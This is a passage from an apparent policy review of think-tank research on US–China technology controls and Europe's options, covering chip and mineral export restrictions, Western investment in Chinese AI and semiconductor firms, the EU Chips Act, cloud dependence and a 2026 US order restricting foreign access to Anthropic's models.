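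Substitution has gone further in mature-node chips, which American controls mostly do not cover. In December 2025, amid fears of a flood of cheap exports, Washington announced tariffs on Chinese chips that are to start in June 2027. IFRI's 2024 memo, *China's Mature Node Overcapacity*, argues that China is decoupling from the world market instead of flooding it. The memo predicts that growing Chinese demand will absorb much of the new production, so European and American chipmakers are more likely to lose customers in China than to face a surge of Chinese chips in their own markets. This forecast depends on Chinese demand keeping pace with the new factories. If it does, American tariffs would do little for a European company whose Chinese customers have switched to a local supplier.

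### China's answer in minerals

China has chokepoints too. It dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, which go into some chips, and the refining of rare earths, which are used in strong magnets for cars and weapons. In December 2024, a day after a large round of American chip controls, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, during the tariff dispute, it required licences to export seven rare earths and related magnets, and within weeks some car factories in the United States and Europe had to stop production.

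These restrictions changed American policy. After talks in London that June, Washington lifted the limits it had just placed on exports of chip-design software to China. When it allowed H20 sales to China again in July, Lutnick linked the decision to the agreement on magnets.

The pattern repeated in the autumn. On 29 September Washington published its 50% rule for affiliates of companies on the Entity List. *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, the Chinese scholar Cui's account of the dispute, begins with this rule. Ten days later Beijing announced rare-earth controls that would cover even foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese material, much as American extraterritorial rules do. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. He and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October, and each government then suspended its new controls for a year.

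Both sides have since renewed parts of the truce for short periods. When Washington extended its suspension of the 50% rule to January, China extended its own suspension of controls on 16 American organisations by two months from 10 November (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). China's export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony stays suspended until 27 January (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). A separate ban on sales of dual-use goods to American military users remains in force (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). Beijing has kept the ban that applies only to military users and uses the broader metals ban for bargaining.

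The trade specialist Emily Benson told Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, that such pressure limits Washington's ability to keep a consistent export control policy. The concessions of 2025 support this view, but the events of November 2026 suggest the limit is loose. Washington issued its rule on remote access during the truce, and China still extended the mineral suspension eight days later. Beijing may be saving its leverage for January, when the suspensions run out.

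### American and European money in Chinese technology

Controls on goods do not stop American or European investors from financing the Chinese companies that are trying to replace those goods. On 9 August 2023 Biden ordered notification requirements and prohibitions for American investment in Chinese semiconductors, AI and quantum technology. *How to Curb Investments in Chinese Technology* (Velliet, 2023) explains that Washington was less concerned about the money than about the technology transfers and "intangible benefits" that come with it. An experienced investor can offer a young company advice, contacts and a well-known name. Velliet traces this concern to the 1980s and says the political response grew stronger in 2018.

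Little public data existed on the size of these investments. Velliet (2024), in *Financer son rival*, the French text of *Funding a Rival*, tries to measure those made from 2003 to 2023 with Crunchbase, a commercial database of company finance. She adds biotechnology to the three American sectors. She searched Crunchbase's company descriptions for terms such as "machine learning" or "integrated circuit", drawn largely from American and European policy documents. The search found 7,660 companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, which had raised money in 10,015 funding rounds. She counts a round with three investors as three transactions.

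| Sector | Chinese companies | All transactions | By Chinese investors | By US investors | By EU investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3,542 | 10,371 | 7,992 | 752 | 96 |
| Biotechnology | 2,397 | 7,248 | 5,661 | 523 | 36 |
| Semiconductors | 1,663 | 4,896 | 3,848 | 325 | 17 |
| Quantum | 58 | 89 | 81 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 7,660 | 22,604 | 17,582 | 1,602 | 149 |

Americans made about 7% of the transactions and were by far the largest foreign group. Germans made 49 transactions and the French 36. American or EU investors took part in only 12% of the rounds, usually alongside Chinese partners. The number of rounds with an American investor fell from 155 in 2021 to 76 in 2023. Velliet attributes this fall more to China's politics and economy than to the planned American restrictions.

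Fundraising in China's semiconductor sector rose sharply from 2019, the year Washington put Huawei on the Entity List. Seven of the ten largest rounds took place in 2021 or later, and the Big Fund joined three of them. The timing fits the argument that controls encourage substitution, although the largest investment, nearly $22 billion from the China Development Bank for the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup, came in 2017. American chip companies also invested, with Intel making 49 investments in Chinese chips and AI and Qualcomm 33, a third of them after 2019.

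Velliet also compared her data with the US Entity List and a list of companies that the US government links to China's military-industrial complex. At least twelve Chinese AI and chip companies now on one or both lists had received American investment, and seven of the ten most active American investors had backed a company now under sanctions. Most of these investments came before the companies were listed, though often after their work for the police or army had become known. Goldman Sachs invested in the AI company 4Paradigm in 2021, a year after it had agreed to supply battlefield command software to a Chinese military academy. The US government listed 4Paradigm in 2023.

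Some investors put money into Chinese companies that were already on the Entity List. Two American funds joined a 2020 round for SenseTime, a facial recognition company that Washington had listed in 2019 over abuses against Uyghurs. Washington listed the chip company SJ Semi in 2020, along with SMIC, though Velliet gives both 2020 and 2022 as the year of SJ Semi's listing. SJ Semi raised money from the American fund Walden International and a small German fund in 2022, and from another American fund in 2023. These investments were not illegal in themselves, because the Entity List restricts exports, not investment.

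Velliet concludes in *Funding A Rival* (the English summary) that limits on Western investment can have only a limited effect on Chinese technology, since Chinese investors carry out over three quarters of the transactions. This argument is convincing for money but applies less to the intangible benefits of investment, which were Washington's main concern and can't be measured by counting transactions. The founders of Parkway Venture Capital, one of the two funds that invested in SenseTime in 2020, say that their advice is worth more to start-ups than their capital.

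The data also have gaps, most of which Velliet acknowledges:

- Crunchbase gives the sum raised in about two thirds of venture capital and private equity rounds, and never each investor's share. A small stake therefore counts as much as a huge one.
- Nationality depends on an investor's headquarters. The most active "Chinese" investor is Sequoia Capital China, which began as a branch of an American firm and got about half its backers from the United States. In the other direction, all 12 Portuguese transactions came from a subsidiary of a Chinese securities firm.
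- Crunchbase leaves out joint ventures and greenfield projects, in which a company builds new facilities abroad. Greenfield projects make up about two thirds of all European investment in China by value, according to an estimate by Rhodium Group that Velliet cites.
- A committee of the US Congress with access to confidential company files found investments that were missing from the databases.

Most of these gaps probably make Western involvement look smaller than it is. The effect of the search terms is less certain, because they bring in companies for which AI or chips are a sideline. Velliet recommends more disclosure before any new restrictions. That order is sensible for Europe, because governments there know least.

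The US Treasury's rules on outbound investment took effect in January 2025. They ban some American investments in Chinese chips, AI and quantum technology, require investors to report others, and require Americans to prevent foreign companies they control from making the banned investments. In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law and added hypersonic systems and high-performance computing. Velliet had predicted further measures in 2023. The European Commission has been more cautious. In January 2025 it recommended that member states review their companies' investments outside the EU in chips, AI and quantum technology, going back to 2021, but it could not oblige them to do so. Neither the American rules nor the Commission's review covers biotechnology, which accounts for about a third of the American transactions that Velliet counted.

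## What Europe and France should do

Like much of Europe's response to the rivalry, the Commission's review of outbound investment is cautious because member states disagree about how closely to follow Washington. Most of the advice they get recommends one of three options. They could align with American controls in return for access to American chips, cloud services and AI models. They could build more of these themselves and strengthen the laws that protect European companies from foreign pressure. Or they could keep enough independence to deal with both powers.

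IFRI's papers tend to recommend both building European capacity and keeping room to manoeuvre. In *Convince and Coerce*, Velliet wanted Europe to keep its ability to decide for itself while continuing to talk to Washington. None of her colleagues recommends simply adopting the American controls.

### Companies caught between two sets of rules

On 15 October 2020, IFRI published Nardon's *Technology Strategies in China and the United States, and the Challenges for European Companies*, a joint report with nine authors. It describes companies under pressure from both American re-export rules and a Chinese industrial policy that extracts technology from foreign investors.

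In their chapter on doing business in China, Laurence Nardon and Velliet give the example of Gamesa, a Spanish manufacturer that had more than a third of the Chinese wind turbine market in 2005. That July, Beijing told wind farms to buy equipment with at least 70% of its value made in China. Gamesa taught local suppliers to make its parts, and they began selling to its Chinese competitors. Five years later, Gamesa's share was 3%. Nardon and Velliet still did not advise companies to avoid China. They wanted the EU to negotiate with Beijing as a bloc, since a single member state has too little leverage.

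Jean-François Bureau, a consultant, uses communications satellites to illustrate Europe's dependence on American parts. Thales Alenia Space planned a satellite free of parts covered by US arms export rules so it could sell to more countries, but struggled to do without American components. European companies that want to escape American rules on AI chips have the same problem on a larger scale.

Éric-André Martin of IFRI says Europe has to reconcile three contradictory requirements: protecting its competitiveness and technology, keeping sensitive goods out of the wrong hands, and preventing export controls from being used to cut it off from China. He does not rank them, so his chapter states the problem well but is little help to a Dutch minister deciding whether ASML may service a machine in Shanghai.

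### The case for staying close to Washington

Europe could not quickly replace what it buys from American companies. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of the European cloud market and European providers about 15%. Aligning with American controls could reduce the risk of losing access, since Washington is presumably less likely to cut off a partner that enforces the same rules. It may also give Europeans some influence over those rules. Joint controls also do more damage to their target than unilateral ones. *Fishing for Chips* (Poitiers and Weil, 2022) cites reports that the chip embargo on Russia, which the EU imposed with the United States, Japan, Taiwan and others, disrupted Russian missile and tank production within months.

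In *Build AI, Don't Block Access*, Barczentewicz (2026) makes the most detailed case for staying within the American-led system. He wrote it while the Commission was preparing a Cloud and AI Development Act. The heads of 25 European cloud companies, with French support, wanted the law to reserve part of public procurement for European providers and exclude those subject to foreign extraterritorial law. Barczentewicz replies that Europe has too few strong alternatives to the foreign providers. In an April 2026 ranking of AI cloud providers by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, only three with headquarters in the EU reached the top three tiers. They included the French company Scaleway and Nebius, which came out of the break-up of the Russian company Yandex.

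He adds that advanced chips, memory and packaging will remain scarce until at least 2027, and that large AI companies have already booked much of the capacity for years ahead. He therefore calls a ban on American providers "self-rationing" that would leave European users with slower research and weaker tools long before it produced any European alternative.

Barczentewicz works for the International Center for Law & Economics, which takes money from companies on both sides of such disputes. His evidence of dependence is strong, and he is careful to limit the argument to the most advanced AI. He accepts that a rule requiring European providers for smaller models might do users little harm.

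It is less clear that alignment would guarantee access. The Biden administration's worldwide chip limits, published in January 2025, put Poland and the Baltic states, some of Washington's most loyal allies, in a lower category than France or Germany. The Dutch have restricted ASML's sales several times and still face the MATCH Act. The US government cut Europeans off from American AI less than four weeks after Barczentewicz published his warning about them shutting themselves out of it.

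### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to people "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), so it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone. The administration said it feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning bypass their safeguards against misuse.

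The ban ended in stages. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and customers around the world got Fable back the next day (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

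Some European lawmakers said Washington had a "kill switch". Velliet told Bergen and Nussbaum, in *Trump's Anthropic Crackdown Sets Off AI Alarms for US Allies*, that the decision "materializes a risk that had been on everyone's mind outside of the US". She expected Mistral, the French company she called Europe's only large developer of AI models, to gain in the long run.

Her first point is hard to dispute. The order treated a French bank and a Chinese military laboratory alike, and when the government relaxed it, American organisations came first. This seriously weakens the argument for alignment as insurance.

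The immediate damage was small, however. A week into the ban, AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable to Fable and still available, and correctly predicted that Anthropic and the government would reach an agreement. But OpenAI then agreed to Washington's request to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A European customer who switches from one American supplier to another can still lose access because of a decision by the same government.

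Velliet's prediction about Mistral is plausible, since a company that fears another ban has reason to keep a European supplier in reserve, even one with weaker models. Mistral can protect a customer against losing access to a model, but it relies on Nvidia chips, so an American restriction on chips would affect Mistral itself.

IFRI's technology centre has published studies in 2026 on quantum technology, defence innovation and digital regulation. Its output on the chip rules of 2025 and 2026 and on Europe's supply of compute seems to have been mainly comment, such as remarks to journalists.

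### Which chips to make in Europe

The EU Chips Act, in force since September 2023, is supposed to raise the EU's share of world production capacity from roughly 10% in 2022 to 20% by 2030, with 43 billion euros of EU money and state aid (Insisa, *Beyond the European Chips Act*, 2026). It funds research and lets governments subsidise kinds of factory that Europe does not yet have. In a shortage, the Commission can buy chips for member states and make subsidised factories serve European customers first.

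The target does not specify which chips. Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, wanted factories for the most advanced ones, below 2 nanometres. The argument for attracting such factories is mainly about security. *Groundbreaking Chip Sovereignty* (Ebrahimi, 2024) puts TSMC's share of the world's capacity for leading-edge logic chips at 92% and Samsung's at 8%, so a war over Taiwan could cut off nearly all the supply. A foreign company could also bring the technology to Europe sooner than a European one could develop it. In IFRI's 2020 report, André Loesekrug-Pietri, who runs a European innovation initiative, listed chips below 10 nanometres among the technologies Europe has to master to remain sovereign, but Sofia Bournou of the employers' federation BusinessEurope called self-sufficiency "not only impossible but also unrealistic" in the same report.

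Ebrahimi would instead focus "the lion's share of funding on domestic European firms" that make mainstream chips. STMicroelectronics, Infineon and NXP already sell these to European carmakers and industrial companies, and three quarters of France's 7 billion euros of chip exports stay in Europe. He also worries that the benefits of subsidies will go abroad. His model for preventing this is Leti, a largely state-funded French research institute that keeps its patents and licenses them on better terms to French and European companies. To find the next ASML, he would rely more on private capital than on grants. European pension funds had only 0.01% of their assets in European venture capital in 2022, and he wants governments to loosen the rules and consider tax incentives.

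Poitiers and Weil are sceptical of any race to build factories. They count $721 billion of announced public support for chips worldwide and expect some of it to end up in unprofitable plants. They argue that Europe has little demand for leading-edge chips, since most phones and computers are assembled in Asia. It also has little money of its own to offer. Of the 11 billion euros the Commission advertised for its research initiative, less than 4 billion came from the EU budget, and most of that was already earmarked for chips. TSMC alone was investing over $30 billion a year. They recommend that Europe concentrate on chip design and research, and coordinate subsidies with partners such as the United States instead of bidding against them.

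Both papers are by outside authors. Ebrahimi writes a newsletter on chip policy, and Poitiers and Weil were researchers at Bruegel, a Brussels think tank.

Events have mostly supported the sceptics. The first project under the new subsidy rule was to be a 17 billion euro Intel factory in Magdeburg, with the German government paying 40%. Intel postponed it in 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, said the EU was very unlikely to reach 20%, citing the Commission's forecast of 11.7% by 2030.

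One of Poitiers and Weil's arguments has aged less well, because AI data centres need leading-edge chips and Europe now wants many more of those data centres. A TSMC factory making such chips in Germany would give Europe a source of supply if war broke out in Asia. But the factory would still use American machines, so Washington could still restrict where its chips went under the foreign direct product rule.

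Mainstream chips carry a different risk. In October 2025 the Dutch government announced that it had taken control of key decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple chips. Beijing had by then blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant, and within weeks European carmakers warned that they might have to halt production. The disruption supports Ebrahimi's view that mainstream chips matter most to European industry. It also shows that subsidising factories is not enough, because Nexperia already made many of its chips in Europe but sent them to China for packaging.

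The choice between domestic and foreign firms is also less stark than Ebrahimi suggests. TSMC is building a plant in Dresden with 5 billion euros of German aid, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP each own a tenth of it, though it will make mainstream chips rather than the most advanced ones.

*Autonomy or Indispensability?* (Teer, Bosticco and Calcara, 2025) draws on consultations with fifty people from industry, government and think tanks about four scenarios for 2035. It concludes that Europe should give up on full autonomy and expand the chokepoints that others depend on, within trusted partnerships. This is more realistic than a market share target. But ASML, already Europe's best chokepoint, has attracted American pressure as well as giving the Dutch something to bargain with.

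### Cloud services and legal defences

Europeans also disagree with Washington about how to regulate the American companies they depend on. In *Trump II vs. Digital Governance* (April 2026), Velliet describes the Trump administration's campaign against European digital rules, above all the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. American officials used to complain about protectionism. Now they also accuse the EU of censorship and question its democratic legitimacy. They have threatened tariffs, export controls and restrictions on market access, barred some Europeans from entering the United States, and found allies among far-right members of the European Parliament. One European diplomat told her that these methods are effective because they are combined and unpredictable.

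Velliet advises the EU to hold firm, since "any concession would undermine the EU's credibility". She wants it to speed up work on digital sovereignty and on keeping services running if a supplier withdraws. She also wants companies to find out where they are vulnerable to American pressure. She says the EU should still cooperate with Washington on cybersecurity, fraud and the protection of children online, and talk to Congress and the states as well as the White House.

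Her advice to map vulnerabilities looks especially sound given the June order two months later. Mapping costs little, and a company needs to know which of its services depend on an American licence before it can decide what to replace. Holding firm is riskier, because a government that can restrict chips and AI models can retaliate much more forcefully than with tariffs, and Europe's dependence on American cloud services makes the threat credible.

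The EU has begun buying some protection. In April 2026 the Commission chose four suppliers for cloud services worth up to 180 million euros over six years. It rated three of them as impossible for a non-EU party to block, and gave a lower rating to the fourth, which relies on S3NS, a joint venture between the French company Thales and Google. Only one of the four appears in the top three tiers of SemiAnalysis's ranking. This matters less than Barczentewicz implies if the services are for ordinary administration, which does not need a cluster that can train the largest AI models. Before the Commission presented its cloud law, it was reportedly planning to restrict only sensitive public data, such as health and court records, and not to restrict private companies. That would cover the data governments most need to protect and leave European businesses free to buy the best AI tools.

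Legal protection also has limits. Barczentewicz cites a case in which a Canadian order demanded data that OVH, a French provider, held in Europe, so having a European headquarters did not put the data beyond the reach of foreign law. The EU's anti-coercion instrument, which Poitiers and Weil favoured over chip-specific export controls, took effect in December 2023. It lets the EU respond to economic pressure with tariffs or limits on market access, but only after a qualified majority of member states agrees that coercion has taken place.

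AI Frontiers suggests building leverage by hosting the data centres that American companies need. Anthropic was so short of compute that in May 2026 it agreed to pay a competitor, xAI, $1.25 billion a month for capacity. France is better placed than most countries to do this because it exports nuclear power, and in February 2025 President Macron announced 109 billion euros of planned investment in AI, much of it foreign. Data centres full of Nvidia chips would leave France dependent on American hardware, but they would also make a future ban on European users more expensive for American companies, giving them a reason to lobby against it.

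### Keeping room to deal with both powers

GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, argued in December 2020 that the United States and China were of similar economic importance to the EU, so taking sides would be very costly for European companies. It wanted Europe to use its weight as a counterbalance and to become more independent in technology.

China has since become more valuable as a source of technology. Many of the best open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. No government can switch off a copy that a European company already runs on its own servers, so these models offer some protection against another order like that of June 2026. They also give Europe a reason not to copy every American restriction on Chinese technology. The same independence is harder to achieve in hardware because Europe needs American chips and Chinese minerals, and both the United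 States and China have shown that they will restrict exports to get their way.

Dealing with both also requires Europeans to agree among themselves. ETNC's *Fragmented Europe* (2026), a report by a network of think tanks that includes IFRI, compares how 22 European countries deal with China as a technological power. They have moved from openness towards "de-risking", which means reducing dangerous dependence without ending trade. They still differ on how to do this, partly because some mainly import Chinese consumer goods while others rely on China for industrial supplies or infrastructure. These differences make it easy for Beijing or Washington to press governments one at a time.

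In his chapter on France, John Seaman finds that the country's approach varies by technology. In AI, quantum technology, digital infrastructure and strategic supply chains, France wants European capacity, which limits cooperation with both China and the United States. In green technology, it cares more about competitiveness and is open to Chinese investment, but increasingly on condition that the investor transfers technology to France.

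France is thus asking of Chinese companies what Beijing once asked of Gamesa. The tactic worked for China because Gamesa wanted to keep its place in a fast-growing market. France has a much smaller market to offer, and Seaman doubts that Beijing will let the know-how leave China, given its ambitions and its recent rules to control Chinese investment abroad.
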